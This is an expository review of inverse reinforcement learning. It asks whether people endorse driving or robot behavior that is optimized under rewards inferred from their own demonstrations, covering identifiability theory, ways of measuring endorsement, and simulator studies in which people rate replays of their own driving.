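# Do people endorse behavior optimized under rewards inferred from their own demonstrations?

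## Rewards inferred from demonstrations and ways of measuring endorsement

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward that would explain someone's observed actions. A reward here is a score for each possible way of doing a task, with better ways scoring higher. Engineers use IRL to give a car or a robot a goal that would be hard to specify by hand.

Suppose a driver's car records how she drives to work for a week. These trips are her demonstrations. Software uses them to estimate how much she cares about speed, the gap to the car ahead and other features of the drive, and this estimate is the inferred reward. The next week the car drives itself, choosing whatever scores highest under that reward, which is the optimized behavior. A researcher then asks her whether she would like to travel this way every day. Her approval is endorsement, whether she gives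 it as a rating, as a choice between rides or by continuing to use the car. Her approval seems like good evidence that the car has learned what she wants, but how good depends on what happened at each earlier step, and few studies take the same person through all of them.

### From a week of driving to a reward

Before any learning starts, engineers choose features, the measurable quantities that the reward may depend on. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they wrote, but did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. So they assumed that the reward is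 a weighted sum of known features and let the weights come from the driving. For a whole trip the assumption reads

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory (the sequence of situations and actions that make up the trip), $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along it, and $w$ lists the weights.

Suppose the commuter's car tracks only two features, minutes saved and close approaches to other cars. Her usual trip saves 6 minutes and includes 4 close approaches. She could have taken a calmer trip that saves 3 minutes and includes none. If she was maximizing a weighted sum of the two features, saving 3 more minutes mattered to her at least as much as avoiding 4 close approaches, so avoiding one was worth at most three quarters of a minute to her. Any value between zero and that limit fits her choice. This is a small case of the general problem that many rewards explain the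 same behavior, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

People also make mistakes, and a method that took every trip as perfect would soon run into contradictions. The usual remedy is a model of noisy rationality, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write as

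$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi))$$

Better trips are more likely than worse ones, and the number $\beta$ sets how much more likely. If the commuter's reward has a weight of 0.8 per minute saved and −0.5 per close approach, her usual trip scores 2.8 and the calm one 2.4. At $\beta = 0$ the two trips are equally likely, so her driving carries no information about what she wants. At $\beta = 1$ the usual trip is about one and a half times as likely as the calm one, and at $\beta = 10$ it is about 55 times as likely. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a dissertation on learning rewards from people, calls $\beta$ by its common name, the rationality coefficient. The higher $\beta$ is, the more a late brake counts as evidence that she likes to brake late rather than as a slip.

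Inference uses this model to estimate the weights from the demonstrations. Palan and colleagues start by treating every weight vector of length one or less as equally plausible, then shift probability towards the weights under which the demonstrations were likely. The result is a distribution over weights rather than a single estimate. The proportionality sign in the model stands for division by a sum over every trip she could have made. That sum matters in principle, because a long gap on an empty road reveals little about her taste when no short gap was possible. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık both leave the sum out of the update, which makes it simpler but loses some of the information the alternatives would provide.

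Next, a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that improves behavior by trial and error) searches for the behavior that earns the highest reward in traffic the commuter never met during her week of driving. Palan and colleagues carried out the whole process, from demonstration to rating, with 15 people who each steered a robot arm by keyboard. They trained the robot in simulation on the reward inferred for each person, ran three of the resulting movements on the physical arm in a rearranged workspace, and asked the same person to rate them.

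### Copying actions and comparing rides

Imitation learning in the narrow sense learns a direct mapping from situations to actions, without a reward. If the driver braked in a given situation, the software learns to brake there too. Some researchers also use "imitation learning" for IRL, but Bıyık distinguishes the two by their output, which is a reward for IRL and a policy, or rule for acting, for imitation. Abbeel and Ng objected that replaying a driver's path cannot work on a highway where the traffic is different each time. A reward is useful because it still applies when the situation changes, but this is also a risk, since the car may then do things the demonstrator never did.

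A person can also teach by comparison. The system shows two trajectories, the person picks the better one, and the same exponential model turns the choice into evidence about $w$:

$$P(\text{choose } \xi_1) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta R(\xi_2))}$$

Choosing between robot movements gives much less information than a full demonstration, as Bıyık notes, but people can do it without being good at steering the robot. The two methods also differ in what a person's later endorsement adds. Someone who has spent half an hour picking the movements she likes has already been judging the robot's behavior, so her approval at the end is more of the same kind of evidence. When someone who gave demonstrations is asked whether she approves, she switches from acting to judging, and her judgment may not match her actions.

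Basu states in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that using IRL to personalize a car assumes the user's own driving represents the driving that would be best for that user.

### Why researchers ask the demonstrator

Palan and colleagues simulated a demonstrator with a weight vector they had chosen, then measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched it. Researchers can't make this comparison for a real person because they have no true weight vector to compare against.

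In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue that comparing two rewards directly is unhelpful even when both are known, because rescaling a reward changes its values without changing the best behavior. Counting the situations in which two policies differ can also mislead, since one wrong action at a crucial moment may ruin the task. They favor inverse learning error, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, measured under the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, a researcher can instead count how many of the demonstrator's recorded actions the learned policy reproduces, which assumes that those actions were right, or ask the demonstrator whether she endorses the policy's behavior.

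Abbeel and Ng's early algorithm returns a set of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. They suggest that the designer examine the set and pick an acceptable policy. Their guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature totals, and they say the algorithm may never recover the reward itself. In user studies, the person who gave the demonstrations judges the resulting behavior instead of the designer.

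### Measures of endorsement

The most common instrument is the Likert item, a statement or question that a person answers on a fixed scale, often of seven points. Its wording matters a good deal. Palan and colleagues asked participants separately how much they agreed with "The robot accomplished the task well" and "The robot did what I wanted." They had also told participants to want the robot to get its gripper close to the goal, avoid the block, and stay low over the table. Because this objective was assigned, a high rating may mean only that the robot followed the experimenters' instructions. The commuter had her own objective, so her rating bears more directly on what she cares about.

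Ratings are open to demand characteristics, cues from which participants can guess the answer the researchers hope for. Introducing the car as "the one that learned from you" would give the commuter such a cue. A blind choice guards against this by having her compare several rides without knowing which came from her own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 people in a driving simulator and later had them ride through some of the same maneuvers in several styles, one of them their own. To disguise this, the researchers changed the scenery and the other cars, reordered the maneuvers, and avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout. Participants did judge their own demonstrations, but the cars replayed human driving, so the study didn't test behavior optimized under an inferred reward.

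Willingness to use a system again seems like the most practical test of endorsement, and it can refer to two things. Basu and colleagues asked about people's preference for everyday use of a driving style, while Palan and colleagues asked whether people would want to use the *training system* again. A person could like everything the robot does and still answer no to the second question because each comparison took 45 seconds to appear, a delay that several of Palan's participants complained about.

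Endorsement can also be measured by how often people correct a system. If the commuter never touches a pedal, she may be content. A correction is any later intervention that changes what the system does, such as pressing the brake or pushing a robot's arm. The intervention rate is the share of operating time during which the person overrides or adjusts the system. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) measured this rate and satisfaction for 43 drivers in a simulator. Their system blended each driver's corrections into its planned speeds but did not infer a reward. On average, interventions fell and satisfaction rose. But several drivers rated the non-learning version higher overall, even though they preferred the learned speeds, because the learning version did not explain what it was doing.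 An absence of corrections is even weaker evidence of endorsement on its own, since a passenger may not intervene because she is inattentive or resigned.

Any of these measures can change over time. A first ride may please or alarm the commuter because it is unfamiliar, a novelty effect that fades with use. Human adaptation is slower and can last. After a month with the car, she may expect longer gaps than she used to keep, and may even drive that way herself. Her stated preference, which is what she says in a survey she wants from a car, is separate evidence because she can give it without having seen the car drive.

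Similarity ratings often appear on the same questionnaire as endorsement ratings, but they measure how closely people believe a behavior resembles their own. Asked "How much does this resemble your driving?", the commuter can answer "exactly like me" and still dislike the driving. It helps to separate her own style (how she drives), her perceived own style (the driving she believes resembles hers) and her preferred style (the driving she rates highest). Basu and colleagues put similarity and everyday preference on separate seven-point scales for this reason, and found signs that people may not want their own style.

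Much of the engineering literature still judges a model by how closely it resembles the driver. Schwager and colleagues complain that work on personalized driving functions commonly checks how well a model copies manual driving but not whether the driver is satisfied. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, a method for adjusting a car's driving style, start from the premise that people would expect an automated car to drive much as they do. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalized driving, compares five ways of learning a style by a similarity score. IRL comes last at 0.659, behind direct copying at 0.681 and the benchmark's own method at 0.706. In a separate study with 50 participants, 76 percent on one route and 72 percent on another preferred the benchmark's method to a baseline. These results don't show whether passengers would have liked the IRL car less than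 the cars that imitated drivers more closely.

### Where the sequence can fail

A demonstrator may lack the skill to show what she wants. In *InterPReT* (2026), a study in which laypeople taught a simulated race car by imitation, some participants could not reliably finish the track and demonstrated it in pieces. Participants in Palan and colleagues' study struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." A suitable $\beta$ can account for scattered slips, but not for clumsiness that skews every demonstration in the same direction.

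Features can be missing from the reward. If the commuter hates jerky braking but jerkiness is not a feature, no choice of weights can express that preference. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the true reward that the features leave out, but that part may be large for a passenger prone to carsickness. The form of the reward can also be wrong. In a mini-golf task that Bıyık describes, a robot maximizing a linear reward always aimed near the corners of the area it could reach, wherever the player's favorite target was. Finally, weights that work in one layout can fail in another. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding collisions, so when they moved the obstacle closer, the arm did not even try to reach the goal.

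The model of the person may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every IRL method needs a model of how preferences produce actions, and that the true relation is too complex for a simple model to capture fully. Noisy rationality treats errors as random and worse errors as rarer, but habitual errors recur in the same situations. If the commuter brakes late because she misjudges distances, she does it every day, and the software infers that she likes short gaps.

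Even when the reward is right, the optimizer may find only a mediocre policy. The commuter then gives the reward a low rating without having seen behavior that optimizes it well. Abbeel and Ng set this problem aside in their exposition by assuming that the algorithm finds the best policy.

Finally, she may not want to be driven the way she drives. She drives fast because she is late or bored, or because holding the wheel makes a short gap to the car ahead feel safe, and these reasons may not apply when she is a passenger. IRL could then describe her driving perfectly and still produce a ride she dislikes.

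The commuter's verdict on Friday doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and two of them can cancel out. Software that overweights collision avoidance, as Palan and colleagues' did, would give her a more cautious car than her own driving warranted. If she wants caution as a passenger, she will endorse the car even though the inferred reward is wrong about how she drives.

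## What endorsement can prove about a reward in theory

Suppose none of these failures occurred. The commuter drove exactly as she meant to, the features cover everything she cares about, and the software found the best policy for its reward. Her driving and her approval of the car would still fit many different rewards. Some of those rewards produce the same behavior everywhere, so it makes no difference which one the car has. Others produce the same behavior only on the roads she has driven so far, so she could approve of the car there and still object to how it drives elsewhere.

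### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

The simplest change to a reward that doesn't affect behavior is multiplying it by a positive number. Doubling all the commuter's weights, for example, keeps her possible trips in the same order. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't determine the scale either, unless the researcher already knows β, because only the product of β and the weights appears in the model. A careful driver with mild preferences can therefore behave the same way as a careless one with strong preferences. A reward that scores everything the same is also consistent with the commuter's behavior, because it makes every behavior optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this trivial case alongside rescaling.

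The scale of an inferred reward does matter once engineers add it to another reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into lasting principles, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and a reward for the current task, such as parking. Doubling the weight on courtesy without changing the reward for parking can change how the car parks.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. Attach any number $h(s)$, called a potential, to each situation $s$, and whenever the car moves from $s$ to $s'$ add

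$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

to its reward. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it arrives one step later. Over a whole trip the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $\gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0)$, which depends on where and when the trip ends and where it began. If the potential is zero at the destination, every trip from her driveway changes by the same amount and none gains on another. With no discounting and a potential of 2 on the highway and 0 elsewhere, the car earns 2 each time it joins the highway and loses 2 each time it leaves. Anyone reading this reward would conclude that the commuter loves on-ramps and hates exits, yet the car would drive exactly as before.

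Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except a positive linear transformation may make the resulting policy suboptimal. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with an older experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles because researchers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. If the reward had been based on a potential, the bicycle would have lost the bonus each time it drove away from the goal.

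In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turned the question around and asked which rewards could lie behind a given policy. They characterized all of them, assuming that the policy is optimal, the environment is known and, as Skalse and Abate point out, the reward depends only on the current situation. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the answer is a list of inequalities, which Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, restate as

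$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ lists the discounted feature totals to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on, $a$ is an optimal action, and $b$ is any other. The commuter's limit of three quarters of a minute per close approach is an inequality of this kind. More driving adds more inequalities, but a range of weights usually survives them all, and the all-zero weights always do. To choose within that range, Ng and Russell suggested favoring a reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. This is a sensible tie-breaker, though nothing guarantees that a person's own reward has this property.

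Later work on *partial identifiability*, meaning how far even unlimited data can narrow down a reward, gives exact answers for more kinds of demonstrator. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that a policy showing every optimal action in every situation determines the reward only up to changes that preserve those optimal actions. Many changes do this, including scaling and shaping. A noisily rational policy with a known β narrows the reward down further, leaving it undetermined only up to shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep their average the same.

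Shifting reward between an action's outcomes can leave behavior unchanged until the odds of those outcomes change. Suppose the highway is clear on half of all mornings, and a side road is always worth 6. One reward gives 10 for a clear highway and 0 for a jammed one. Another gives 0 for clear and 10 for jammed. Both average 5, so the car takes the side road under either reward. In a city where the highway is clear nine mornings in ten, the averages become 9 and 1, and the car takes the highway only under the first reward. A commuter is unlikely to prefer traffic jams, but her choice of road in the first city doesn't rule out the second reward. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in the odds, however small. In the worst case, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly is as far from the true one in the new environment as their measure allows. They proved the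 same for a change in the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues add that their version of the result depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome. If the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, there are no outcomes to shift reward between.

Finally, some weights matter only in situations that haven't come up. If the commuter has never driven in snow, her trips contain almost no evidence about how she would trade speed against the risk of skidding. Skalse and colleagues show that when an optimal demonstrator never visits certain situations, the demonstrations barely constrain the reward there. They rule out only rewards high enough to make a detour into those situations worthwhile.

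### Two rewards that agree until the room changes

A robot has to cross a room with an obstacle in it. Reward A is progress minus proximity to the obstacle, and reward B is progress minus three times proximity. In the training room the robot has three options.

| Option | Progress | Proximity | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the obstacle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pass wide of it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
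| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wide path scores highest under both rewards, so the robot takes it. Then someone moves the robot to a room where only the close path reaches the goal. Going scores 0.5 under A, so the robot goes, but −0.5 under B, so it stays where it is, much as Palan and colleagues' arm did when they moved the obstacle. A person's sincere approval of what the robot did in the training room gives no evidence about whether it will go or stay in the new one.

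The robot could try to decide without asking anyone. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the methods for doing this into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits the demonstrations, the second chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across all the fitting rewards, and the third chooses the policy with the smallest average shortfall. They prefer the third because the first tends to be too optimistic and the second too conservative. In the new room, neither the second nor the third method can choose between going and staying. If A and B are equally likely, both options average zero reward, and each risks a shortfall of 0.5. The robot would need to know how much the person minds proximity, which she hasn't yet had occasion to show.

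### Behavior, ranking and reward

When the person approves of the wide path, a researcher might conclude that the robot behaved well in this room, that it ranks the available options as she does, or that it has her reward. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. We can see how much evidence each needs by writing both rewards as progress minus $k$ times proximity, with $k = 1$ for A and $k = 3$ for B.

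The wide path is the best of the three for every $k$ between 0 and 10. If she agrees that it is best, that validates the behavior but doesn't narrow $k$ within that range. Her ranking of the other two can narrow it. If she would rather see the robot pass close than stay put, $k$ must be below 2. That rules out B, so her ranking distinguishes the two rewards without anyone having to build a new room.

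Even so, the ranking doesn't validate the reward. The three options rank in the same order with $k = 1$ and $k = 1.5$, but in a room where the only path has a proximity of 0.8, going scores 0.2 with $k = 1$ and −0.2 with $k = 1.5$. To validate the reward, a researcher has to know $k$ closely enough to predict the right choice in every room where the robot may work. The researcher doesn't need to determine scaling or shaping, because they never change that choice as long as the discount factor stays the same.

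Skalse and Abate proved that in every environment with more than one situation or more than two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks the remaining policies differently. In theory, a noisily rational demonstrator's mistakes reveal how her reward ranks those remaining policies. At β = 1, someone with reward A would pass close about 1.6 times as often as she stayed put, while someone with reward B would pass close only about 0.6 times as often. So with unlimited data and the correct model of her errors, every reward that fits her behavior ranks all policies in that environment the same way. This still holds if β is wrong, but it can fail if her behavior departs from the model in any other way, as people's habitual errors do.

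Researchers face a similar gap when they evaluate their methods. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) warns that a learned reward may be wrong even when the resulting policies perform well, and proposes a way to measure the distance between rewards directly. In its experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies would perform, even in environments not used for learning. But calculating this distance requires the true reward, so it can't replace a person's judgment.

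### What one verdict is worth

Few verdicts settle whether an inferred reward is right, so it makes sense to ask how far one verdict should shift a researcher's belief. Here, a reward is right if, in the settings where the robot will work, optimizing it produces behavior that meets a standard Brown and colleagues use for policies. From every starting situation, the behavior must come within some tolerance of the best possible under the person's own reward. The definition doesn't require every weight to be exact, because no finite amount of evidence could establish that.

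Say a researcher gives the inferred reward an even chance of being right. A person approves 90 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong, because a wrong reward often produces acceptable behavior. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reward is right after an approval is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

After a rejection it is

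$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.2$$

Approval raises the researcher's confidence that the reward is right by 10 points, and rejection lowers it by 30. Approval multiplies the odds by 1.5 and rejection divides them by 4, so it takes four independent approvals to outweigh one rejection. A rejection still doesn't prove the reward is wrong, because the optimizer may have done a poor job or the person may have misjudged the behavior.

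The result also depends on the starting probability. If the researcher had given the reward only a 20 percent chance, an approval would have raised that to 27 percent. An even chance may be too high, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations.

The strength of the evidence from endorsement depends on the ratio between the two approval rates. An approval rate of 90 percent is no evidence for a reward if people would approve of the wrong reward's behavior just as often. This is the case for A and B in the training room, so an even prior stays even. A study that nudges people towards approval also weakens the evidence, because it raises the approval rate for wrong rewards.

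Repeating the same test adds little evidence. Six independent approvals would raise a prior of 50 percent to about 92 percent, but six approvals of the same wide path in the same room are hardly independent, because whatever made a wrong reward look acceptable the first time will do so again. The researcher learns that the person is consistent, but confidence in the reward stays near 60 percent.

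### Better questions to ask

A person's approval is more informative about her reward when the robot is in a new situation, and most informative when the plausible rewards disagree about what to do there. Suppose a robot with reward A is in the room where only the close path reaches the goal, and it takes that path. Suppose also that the person approves 90 percent of the time if her own reward is A, and 20 percent of the time if it is B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, approval raises the probability of A from 50 to 82 percent, and rejection lowers it to 11 percent. Testing the robot in a room with different wallpaper but the same three paths would add no information.

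Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that picks each task so that the person's choice halves the range of possible values for the reward. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. For the robot, the researcher would build rooms whose only path passes the obstacle at a chosen proximity. If $k$ is between 0 and 10, seven such rooms narrow it to a range of less than 0.1, provided the person never errs. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a related result for noisy behavior. If the same reward guides behavior in two environments that differ enough in their discount rates or in how actions lead to outcomes, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant.

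The alternatives the person is offered matter as much as the setting. If she can choose only between the wide path and a robot that drives into the obstacle, she will choose the wide path whatever her $k$ is, so her choice is no evidence for A over B. A strong alternative is one she would pick if the inferred reward were wrong. In the training room, the wide path is best under both rewards, so the useful comparison is between the close path and staying put.

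Choices between gambles can reveal more about her reward in the same room. Suppose she can choose between the close path for certain and a coin flip between the wide path and staying put. With $k = 1$, the close path scores 0.5 and the coin flip averages 0.45, so she takes the close path. With $k = 1.5$, the close path scores 0.25 and the coin flip averages 0.425, so she takes the coin flip. Skalse and colleagues proved that a complete set of preferences between gambles over trajectories determines the reward up to scaling, shaping and anything the robot could never reach. This result applies to someone who cares only about average reward. Skalse and Abate note that people are often sensitive to risk, in which case a dislike of coin flips could be mistaken for a tolerance of obstacles.

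Brown and colleagues frame the problem as designing a "driver's test" for robots. They want to ask as few questions as possible while limiting both false positives, where a misaligned robot passes, and false negatives, where an aligned one fails. In the example above, the wrong reward's 60 percent approval rate is a very high false positive rate. For each question, the robot picks which of two trajectories it ranks higher, and the test compares its answer with the person's. In one small grid world, two well-chosen questions were enough to verify any rational robot that scores trajectories by the same features. In a driving simulation with an artificial person whose reward they knew, the best tests made no errors, including one with only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 percent accurate.

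They also proved that two specially built environments are enough to verify a robot across every environment with the same situations and the same reward. The tester in this proof knows her own reward, can build any environment, and can inspect everything the robot would do in it. The commuter can do none of these things, because she can't write down her weights and her car drives on public roads.

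### Whether endorsed behavior is all a user needs

The commuter might reply that she doesn't care which reward the car uses as long as it drives well. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee supports her, since it doesn't depend on recovering the expert's reward. Skalse and colleagues also say that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same result. But Skalse and Abate say that the inferred preferences must match a person's real ones when IRL is used to find out what she wants, though not when it is used to imitate her.

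Amin and colleagues come closest to a formal model of living with a system that one keeps judging. Each day brings a task, chosen by circumstance, and the system proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person is satisfied and does nothing. Otherwise this counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she wanted. With $d$ unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, the total number of mistakes never exceeds

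$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}\right)$$

For two weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 mistakes, and for ten weights it is just over 1,000. The system never has to identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, it can repeat what she showed it.

So the reply holds for someone whose situations recur and who notices what matters in them. But a good copy of her behavior would serve her equally well, which removes most of the reason for inferring a reward. The reward was meant for situations she never demonstrated, where her past approval is weakest as evidence. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system is likely to err when a task is unfamiliar. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of unavoidable mistakes grows with the number of weights. The bound therefore protects a user who can keep correcting the system for as long as new situations arise,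 but not someone who approves of a car once and then stops supervising it.

Amin and colleagues also suggest that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realize it is suboptimal. That seems right for comfort, since a difference she can't feel doesn't harm her, but wrong for risks. If her car passes parked cars too closely to stop for an opening door, she will be satisfied with every trip until a door opens. That trip then counts as one mistake toward the bound, the same as a slow detour.

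## Blind tests of people's own driving

A researcher can test whether the commuter would want a car that drives exactly as she does by recording her driving and replaying it while she rides as a passenger. This can be done before asking whether a car has inferred her reward correctly. The replay uses no features, weights or planner, so if she dislikes it, errors in those can't be the reason.

### Four rides without labels

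Basu and colleagues ran their replay test in two sessions. In the first, 15 students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a projection screen. They practiced until they felt they were driving normally, and the researchers asked them to treat speed limits as they usually would. In the second, on a later date, they rode as passengers through four test tasks from the same route. In tasks 1 and 2, the car changed lanes to pass a slower car on an expressway and then merged back. In task 3, it approached a stop light and turned left, and in task 4, it turned right on green without stopping.

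Each participant rode through every task in four unlabeled styles, in random order: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. They then rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving.

In pilot tests, some participants recognized their own driving even though the researchers had changed the scenery. They recognized it from the simulator's quirks, such as a stiff brake that had made them stop too early. For the main study, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway, without changing the gaps to other cars.

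To compare styles, Basu and colleagues gave each drive a defensiveness score. They measured features such as the time gap to the car ahead, the distance at which the driver began braking for an intersection, and the top speed in a turn. They normalized each feature across participants, reversed the ones where a lower value is more defensive, and took the average:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{f=1}^{n_t} z_{i,f}$$

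Here $z_{i,f}$ is participant $i$'s normalized value on feature $f$, and $n_t$ is the number of features for task $t$. A score near zero is about average for the group, and a higher score means more defensive driving.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the person's own (p = .0121), but the difference varied by task.

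| Task | Score of the aggressive car | Score of the defensive car | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77 | −0.22 | Slightly less defensive on average, not significant |
| 2 | −0.89 | 1.33 | Significantly different |
| 3 | −1.82 | 0.77 | Significantly different |
| 4 | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Participants also had trouble recognizing their own driving. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 percent did not pick it as the ride most like theirs. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they preferred, but only .40 with that of their actual style. During a replay of their own driving, one participant complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

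### How much the result can bear

A weakness of the statistical test is that Basu and colleagues seem to have treated all the answers as independent, although they came from the same 15 people. Each person did four tasks, which gives 60 comparisons between preferred and own style, and when someone gave several rides the same top rating, each of those rides counted as a data point. The result stands if each person's answers were unrelated to one another, but if they were identical, the same average difference across 15 people would give a t-statistic of about 1.3 instead of the reported 2.58, well short of significance. The correct value is probably between the two.

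The choice of rides also affected the result. In task 1, even the "defensive" car scored as less defensive than the group's average, so a typical participant who liked it best counted as wanting a *less* defensive ride. Basu and colleagues conclude from the differences between tasks that preferences depend on context. They may be right, but some of the variation could come from how extreme the two reference cars were. Careless choices can't explain the shift towards defensive driving in task 3, however, because the aggressive car was much further from average than the defensive one, and picking at random would have pulled the average towards aggression.

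I would also be wary of concluding from the study that people in general dislike their own driving. The other six participants apparently gave their own style a top rating on all four tasks. Someone choosing one ride at random on each task would have a 1 in 256 chance of picking their own every time, although tied ratings make a result like theirs more likely.

The sample was small and young, with twelve of the participants aged 18 to 24. Those with a year or less of driving experience couldn't use the simulator properly, so their recordings may reflect trouble with the simulator more than their driving style. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel braking or turns. They could rate only four rides, so the study identified the best of those four, which may be quite different from the ride they wanted most.

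### Replays in other simulators

Other researchers have repeated the test with different results, and they disagree about what the results show overall. *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, a study of speed preferences, describes earlier work as converging on a benefit from imitating the driver. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

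Haselberger and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to repeating Basu's with motion added. They used a simulator on a moving platform and a digital copy of a real country road with more than 30 curves. Participants first drove the road, supposedly to learn the route, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Participants then rode in a replay of their own driving and in three computer-controlled styles: a passive one that cornered gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, one that kept to the center of the lane, and a sporty one that cut corners. Among the 32 people who finished, average comfort out of ten was 8.4 for the passive style, 7.9 for the centered one, 7.1 for the replay and 5.8 for the sporty one. Participants also trusted the passive car more than their own replay. Only 18 percent said afterwards that they had clearly recognized their own driving.

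So the preference for a calmer driving style than one's own doesn't depend on using a stationary simulator. But the computer controlled the speed even while people drove manually, so these ratings concern steering and lane position and provide little evidence about speed or following distance.

The results were more favorable to people's own driving in an experiment at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) reports that most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one. According to *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017), 41 people in a moving simulator each overtook a slower car 25 times in each of three traffic situations. The researchers sorted the maneuvers into four typical styles per situation and picked a representative one for each driver. Three months later, 35 of the drivers returned,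 watched overtaking maneuvers in sets of three, and named the best and worst of each set. Their own style was among the options.

On average, people rated their own style positively in all three situations. But drivers who left short gaps and accelerated hard sideways preferred larger gaps and gentler movements when the car drove itself, and some others preferred a style contrary to their own. Every participant disliked rides with small safety margins and high acceleration. Each driver supplied 25 examples per situation, so a single bad maneuver was less likely to misrepresent the person's style than in a study that recorded one drive.

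Käthner and Griesche also used manual driving to predict which style a person would prefer, without assuming it would match the person's own. They scored each style by how often drivers called it best minus how often they called it worst, divided by the number of times they rated it. When a fast car was approaching in the left lane, the style that was best on average scored 0.23, and the individually predicted styles averaged 0.48. The researchers seem to have built the predictor from these same drivers' choices, so it would probably do less well for new drivers. Still, the result suggests that people's driving can help predict which style they prefer, even when it differs from their own.

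In a simulator study by Hartwich, Pech and colleagues at Chemnitz University of Technology (*Abschlussbericht „DriveMe“*, a project report), younger drivers tended to find their own driving style more comfortable, while older drivers tended to prefer someone else's. Twenty drivers aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged 65 or over drove a route in a stationary simulator and then rode in a replay of their drive. About six weeks later they rode in the same replay again and in replays of two drives by other participants. The older drivers also enjoyed a ride more the faster it was compared with their own driving.

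This disguise was weaker than the one Basu and colleagues used, since everyone had already ridden in their own replay. The two kinds of ride may also have differed in quality. Only 16 of the 40 recorded drives were free of mistakes and implausible maneuvers, and the researchers drew the other people's rides from those 16. They don't seem to have screened people's own rides in the same way. The difference between age groups was significant for comfort ratings after the ride, but not for the discomfort that people signaled with a hand control during it.

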